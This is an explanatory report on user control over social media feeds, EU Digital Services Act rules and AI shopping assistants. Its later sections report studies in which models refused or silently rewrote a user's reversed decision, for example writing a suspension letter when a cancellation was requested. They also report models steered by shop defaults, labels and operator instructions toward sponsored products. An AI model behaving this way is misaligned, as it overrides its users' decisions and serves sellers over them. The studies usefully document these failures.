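Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, makes such research easier. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers that lets its researchers assign different algorithms to different users and store what each algorithm would have recommended. They still face the problem that users influence one another. If one group's likes make a post popular, the other group may see it too.

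### Whether the buttons work

Platforms have long offered buttons for correcting a feed. Clicking "like" or "dislike" on YouTube had a minimal effect on later recommendations, according to a Fortune (2022) report on an audit by the nonprofit Mozilla.

TikTok's "Not interested" button can greatly reduce unwanted videos, but only briefly. Some users had complained that the app forgot what they had marked "Not interested" (Northeastern Global News, 2026). *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok using automated accounts that behaved like users who had lost interest in a topic. The audit found that the button was the most effective explicit signal, but that TikTok had made it hard to find in the interface. Shopifreaks reports that the button cut unwanted videos by 84%, compared with 48% from skipping them (*TikTok's 'not interested' feedback cuts unwanted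 videos 84% but only briefly*, 2026).

Once the accounts stopped pressing the button, the topic dominated many of their feeds again. One of the topics was sports betting, so a person trying to give up gambling might have to keep pressing the button to avoid betting videos. Because the accounts were automated, the audit can't show how many real users find the button.

An experimental video platform suggests one way a request could wear off. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, describes how it updates a user's score for each topic:

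*new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × rating × the topic's share of the video*

One star counts as a rating of −2 and five stars as 2. Watching at least three quarters of a video without rating it counts as 1. Suppose Sam's score for quarrels is 0.40 and he gives one star to a video that is entirely about a quarrel. His score falls to 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16. If he then watches four more quarrels to the end without rating them, it rises to 0.24, 0.32, 0.39 and finally 0.45, which is above the original 0.40. (This example leaves out the platform's rescaling of the scores.) TikTok's software is far more complex and may start showing unwanted videos again for other reasons. But in any system that treats a refusal as one more piece of evidence, later viewing can outweigh it, unless the designers store the refusal as a lasting instruction.

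### Sliders and the people who use them

Fabbri and colleagues built their platform to find out whether people would use stronger controls. Users could like or dislike a video, move sliders to set their interest in each topic, and change the algorithm itself, for example by asking for more unfamiliar topics. In the first study, 33 people, nearly all in their twenties, each went through 100 recommended videos.

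Of the 33 participants, 27 said they were willing to use the controls. But they used them less as the session went on, except in two rounds that included prompts to try them. The topic sliders gave people the strongest sense of control but also took the most effort. Just under half of the participants agreed that adjusting the settings took little time and effort, and 30% were dissatisfied with their ability to control the recommendations.

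In the second study, which had 20 participants and a revised design, 65% felt able to influence the recommendations directly, but only 45% agreed that the controls had helped them avoid unwanted videos, and 40% that they had seen more of what they preferred. The ten people whom a researcher guided through the session answered more positively, perhaps because they understood the controls better or wanted to please him.

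Neither study had a comparison group without controls, and the simple algorithm and dull videos may explain some of the disappointment. Still, the second study suggests that a slider can increase users' sense of autonomy more than it changes their feed. Offering a slider may also raise expectations, so people judge the same videos more harshly.

Outside the laboratory, many people keep the platform's default. Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants used X's algorithmic feed, which was the default, even though they could switch to the chronological feed in another tab. Some surely preferred the algorithmic feed, but others may never have considered switching.

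### Asking for a feed in words

By mid-2026 several platforms were letting users say what they wanted to see in their feeds. Threads launched a feature called "Your Algo" in June, as WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* reports. Instagram shows users the topics it has inferred for them and lets them ask for more or less of each, according to *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

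People often find it hard to describe a good feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe in writing the Bluesky feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of posts they would rather not see. The others got similar guidance but revised their descriptions on their own. Software built feeds from the descriptions.

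After the interview, 48% of people preferred their new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first one and 23% had no preference. Those who had revised alone were split almost evenly. The interview did not significantly increase frustration or mental effort, so more control need not take more effort if the software asks good questions. The experiment was too short to show whether people kept using their feeds.

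Giving users control also raised their satisfaction with the news in field experiments with a news app. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, let people choose how complex or opinionated an article was, while the event it covered stayed the same. What people read then matched their stated preferences better. Most wanted fewer opinions and more facts, though a significant minority wanted news that fitted their politics.

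A written request can go out of date, or the software can apply it too strongly. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping a log of each user's instructions, where the user can edit them or adjust how strongly each one applies. A user who asked in March to see fewer quarrels could then find that request in the log, and it would stand until he changed it, even if he kept watching quarrels.

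### The Digital Services Act

Three articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act give users some control over recommender systems. Article 38 refers to profiling, which here means using personal data to predict someone's interests.

| Article | Who has to comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs their ability to choose freely |
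| 27 | Online platforms | Terms and conditions that state the main ranking criteria and any options for changing them; if there are several options, a direct and easy way to switch |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | At least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling |

*Enabling Users' Control on Recommender Systems for Short Videos* (Fabbri, Jia and Woerndl) points out that Article 27's duty to make switching easy applies only when a platform offers several options. A smaller platform can therefore avoid this duty by offering no options.

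The District Court of Amsterdam was the first court to interpret these rules for recommender systems. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find and the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user closed them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the court ruled against Meta. It reasoned that someone who has actively chosen a feed without profiling does not undo that choice by opening another part of the app. The court held that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

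Meta argued that the matter belonged to the European Commission and not to national courts. It changed its apps for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, and on 10 March an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. The ruling covers only the Netherlands, but it is the first binding interpretation of Article 27's rule on switching, and courts elsewhere may draw on it.

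The Commission, the main enforcer against the largest platforms, has moved more slowly on these articles. In 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over whether the design of its algorithms encourages addictive behaviour. Its non-binding guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to prioritise what young users explicitly say they want. But Fabbri noted in 2026 that the Commission had still not explained what an easy way to switch should look like. He also examined the audit reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and found that the platforms were doing the minimum. Until March 2025, the space for the main criteria on Facebook's page about how it ranks notifications was blank.

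Votta (2026), in *Autonomy in the Age of Transparency*, argues that even full compliance with the Act would leave the real power with companies. Disclosure gives users more information, but companies still design the choices users face and earn money from their attention. She considers the Act's limits on manipulative design too weak to change this, and warns that the law may lend legitimacy to a system in which private companies govern public speech.

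The Dutch case is the best reply to her. The court ordered Meta to change its interface and stop overriding its users' choices, rather than to provide a better explanation. Fabbri adds that companies also benefit from offering controls, because controls reveal users' preferences more precisely than clicks do. That incentive is limited, since a company can collect this information and still give it a low weight.

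Votta is right about disclosure, and her criticism also applies to the profiled feed, which most people use. The Act lets users leave that feed, but it does not require platforms to give any weight to what users say they want when ranking it. The obstacle is not mainly technical. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers asked people which values mattered to them and used the answers to set the weights for reranking their own feeds.

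## Personal assistants that choose and act for their users

Someone who asks an assistant to buy something may see only the receipt, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can at least skip a post. Because the assistant searches, compares and pays, the user never sees the options it rejected and is less likely to notice if it misunderstood her. Sellers have to influence a program's choice instead of a person's. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) coins the term "mecha-nudges" for changes in presentation that steer AI agents, and cites experiments in which agents were easier to steer than people.

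### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose Tomas tells his assistant to buy wireless headphones to use on the train, for under £150. At every step, the assistant has to guess something Tomas hasn't told it.

| Step | What the assistant does | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Turns the request into criteria | Whether "for the train" means he wants noise cancelling |
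| Questions | Asks about one or two features | How much he cares about the features it doesn't ask about |
| Search | Picks shops and search terms | Whether he would accept a refurbished pair or an unfamiliar seller |
| Comparison | Weighs price, ratings and features | How much more he would pay for a better rating |
| Checkout | Chooses colour, delivery and extras | Whether he wants the warranty that the shop has already ticked |
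| Payment | Charges his card | Whether he wants to approve the purchase first |

An assistant's guess about how much its user values ratings can decide what it buys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop where products' prices, ratings, labels and positions varied randomly. Based on the agents' choices, a seller whose product gained a tenth of a star could raise its price without losing sales by about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and two-thirds with GPT-4.1. If Tomas's choice came down to a £90 pair with 4.4 stars and an otherwise identical £130 pair with 4.5, GPT-4.1 would lean towards the more expensive pair and the other two towards the cheaper one. Tomas never said how much a tenth of a star was worth to him. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that even the same chatbot can recommend different products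 when someone repeats a request.

The assistant's questions can also influence the result. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated shoppers choosing between two products, each with a different strong point. The language model GPT-6 Sol asked each shopper one question. The shopper answered truthfully, and a separate program then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. It recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question, but in 70% when Li had told the model to leave the rival's strong point out of the question. The biased question left the shopper worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none.

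Tomas might care most about noise cancelling, for example, but the assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life. He truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant buys the most comfortable pair, which barely blocks noise. Li's shoppers were artificial, and merely telling the model that the platform would profit from one product changed no choices. The experiment therefore shows that deliberately biased questions can affect choices, but not that real assistants ask them.

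Li also summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to pick them than prominent placement in search results did. But these people were not significantly less likely to keep the book when they could swap it for a dollar, so the promotion didn't clearly leave them with books they valued less.

### Nudges that act on the software

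Full delegation could protect people from some nudges. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an assistant can rank the best product first and still lead a person to a worse one, because of the other products it shows alongside. If the assistant buys the best product itself, the user can't be misled by the comparison. But this only helps if the assistant is harder to distract than its user.

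Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this in a simulated supermarket with six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of 3,600 agents shopped for a meal with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories. In some trials one product was already selected, and in others a label said it had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers alternated which product they promoted, so agents would choose the promoted product about half the time if the nudges had no effect.

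| Nudge | Agents without extended reasoning | Agents with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label for highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning therefore weakened the default's effect and slightly strengthened the label's, but models differed widely. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents were easier to nudge than the people in the original experiment.

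The user had expressed no wishes, so these results don't show that the agents would have ignored them. Each agent's instructions were to select its own "preferred product", and high customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one loaf to another. The effect of defaults is more worrying, because preselection gives no information about a product's quality. A shop could preselect whatever earns it the most, and most of these agents would buy it unless their users had asked for something else.

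The evidence on how a product's position in a list affects an assistant's choice is mixed. In the 2025 mock shop, moving a product from the second row to the first made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 enough more likely to choose it to offset a rough doubling of its price. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel in a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, on average, but one older model favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with records of human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and position affected their final choice mainly when they were set to reason less. A user who picks a faster, cheaper setting may therefore be more influenced by the shop's ranking without knowing it.

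Agents are slightly less likely to choose products labelled as advertising. In the mock shop, a "sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, while the shop's own "overall pick" tag raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. In a later poster on the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. This tendency gives users little protection if the company running the assistant is promoting the product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most of the 23 models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

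Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such influence costs the buyer in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They added a sentence to one of two equivalent products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, an older model, calling headphones a bestseller with over 10,000 customers was worth 13% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other was worth 22%, though the two sentences state the same fact. For Claude Sonnet, the bestseller claim was worth only 2%. That claim carries some information, but a buyer who pays 22% more because of different wording gets nothing in return.

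### Which decisions suit an assistant

In *Who Are We Recommending To?* (September 2026), Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and three colleagues at Spotify propose a "delegation spectrum" for recommender systems. They argue that delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check the result, and mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. As these conditions weaken, they say, the assistant should move from buying to shortlisting, and then to only filtering the options. The table gives some of their examples.

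| Decision | Preferences easy to state | Result easy to check | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Get a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Choose family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a birthday present for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
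| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't always follow the researchers' own rule. For example, the researchers assign more delegation to health insurance than to the morning briefing, although the only difference is that insurance has higher stakes.

A household order is safe to delegate only as far as the user has specified it. If she names the brand of washing powder, the assistant can buy it and check the receipt. But if she writes only "bread", or her usual loaf is out of stock, the assistant is in the same position as Halimeh and colleagues' agents and may take whatever the shop has preselected. A wrong choice matters more if someone at home has a nut allergy.

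Choosing a film for the evening scores low on the first two factors, because people often discover what they want by looking through the options, and no program can check whether they enjoyed the film. Abdollahpouri and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the person. But the stakes are low, so someone who is tired of browsing could reasonably let the assistant start a film and turn it off after ten minutes if they don't like it. None of the three factors accounts for whether a person enjoys browsing or finds it a chore.

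The spectrum works better for the parts of a task than for the whole. A medical appointment, for example, combines several decisions. The assistant can find and book a free slot on Thursday afternoon, and anyone can check the booking. Deciding whether a pain can wait until Thursday is riskier to delegate, because a mistake could be irreversible and the patient may not know which symptoms matter. She could let the assistant book the appointment but decide with a nurse how urgent it is.

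The three factors also leave out whose interests the assistant serves. An order of printer paper can match the instruction exactly and still cost 13% too much because a line about bestsellers influenced the assistant's choice. Abdollahpouri and colleagues list such manipulation as a problem for future research, but it affects even the decisions they consider safest to delegate.

### When earlier conversations override a new decision

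An assistant that remembers its user has to guess less, but it may hold the user to things they no longer want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested this first on six models. Each model and a simulated executive discussed for ten rounds whether the executive had been right to remove an employee. The executive then reversed his position and asked for a letter carrying out the new decision. The five models tested without the earlier discussion wrote all 130 letters. After the discussion, the six models wrote 197 of 270. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only four of 45, usually asking the executive to explain himself first, while GPT-5.5 wrote all 45.

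In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses did what she asked. The models withheld the email in 45 responses and wrote one that merely postponed the stock market listing in 36. A good human adviser might also question a sudden reversal, and in the first scenario Yang's users gave no reason for theirs. But an adviser who quietly rewrites the email instead of asking "are you sure?" takes the decision away from the client.

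Yang then tested how people respond, using scripted replies instead of a live model. In a role-play, 360 Americans managed a $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When the main backer pulled out most of its money, all of them chose to withdraw completely and asked for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

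| What the assistant did | Sent a letter cancelling the investment | Sent a letter only suspending it | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked if they wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Questioned it using their own main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
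| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing this out | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The people in the last row could read the whole letter, ask for changes or hold it back. Most approved it, and they rated the assistant no more inclined to question their decision than the obedient one. Yang therefore distinguishes completing a task from carrying out the user's decision. Approving an output gives a person control over the action only if she notices what it will do. If only sent letters were counted, the assistant that swapped the letter (86.7%) would look almost as good as the obedient one (88.3%).

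It is less clear how many people the swapped letter misled. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but they may have changed their minds before sending the letter, because of it, or only when asked to explain themselves. Even with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people later preferred suspension, and at least 19 of them had already sent a cancellation. The money was also imaginary, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves.

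### Handing over judgements in real conversations

People also ask assistants what to think of their partners and what to write to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the assistant's, or leading them to act against their values. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert counted as disempowerment only if it had one of these effects.

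To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers studied summaries of similar conversations. The ratings mostly measure potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did next.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe cases of users handing over value judgements or actions to the assistant were rarer, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of these problems was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some users asked the assistant whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its verdict. Others had it write romantic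 messages word for word and returned for the next one when they got a reply.

In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot they regret following its advice. The classifier may also have made mistakes in either direction. Its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "mild" case rated "moderate" as agreement.

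In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an assistant to please its users in the moment could therefore make it more likely to decide for them. Such conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

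### Four ways to keep the user in control

A spending limit requires the least attention because the user sets it once, though a low limit requires more because the assistant has to ask for permission more often. A limit works best if the bank or payment service enforces it, because then the assistant can't exceed it by misreading an instruction. It caps the loss from a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice. In Li's simulation, the recommendations stayed within the shopper's budget in all 40 cases, including the 12 in which a biased question left the shopper worse off.

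Asking for confirmation before an irreversible step interrupts the user each time. Yang's experiment gives some idea of the effect, as offering an opinion before writing the letter reduced the share of people who sent it by 28 percentage points. Some of those who didn't send it may have been right to reconsider, but others may have given up when they had to ask again. The swapped letter shows that confirmation can also fail when people have the full text in front of them. Yang recommends that the assistant state any departure from the instruction outside the document, for example "this letter keeps your money invested", and get separate approval for it. That would be quicker to check than the whole letter, but Yang did not test it, and an assistant that has misunderstood the user won't detect the departure. Halimeh and colleagues suggest automatically checking important actions against the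 user's criteria, which would use computing time instead of the user's attention.

Reasons shown to the user take time to read and can look sound even when the choice is bad. In Li's study, an AI judge checked 20 recommendations that followed biased questions. It rated all of them as consistent with the shopper's answers, although five were clearly worse for the shopper. The fault lay in the questions, which a list of reasons would not reveal. Asking the assistant for a comparison is more promising. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short prompts that users could add to their requests, and the best one reduced sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table also shows the user the rejected options. But the test measured what the models recommended, not whether people read the tables or chose better, and the method relies on users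 knowing to ask.

Standing preferences, such as "always choose the cheapest", save users attention until they go out of date. In the mock-shop experiments, telling agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it and less influenced by the shop's "overall pick" tag, which suggests that stating preferences can work. But telling them to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect. Users can apparently change an assistant's priorities more easily than they can remove its biases.

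Revising a preference is harder if the assistant has inferred it from months of conversation. Yang's models wrote every letter when they had no history, so starting a new conversation may be a crude remedy, but the user would have to explain everything again. An editable list of remembered preferences would keep the useful ones, though the user would have to review it from time to time. A new request should not always cancel an old rule. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant never to write complete code for him, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some anyway, it refused, and he was delighted. When a user sets a rule, an assistant could ask whether the rule should still apply if he later asks for the opposite.
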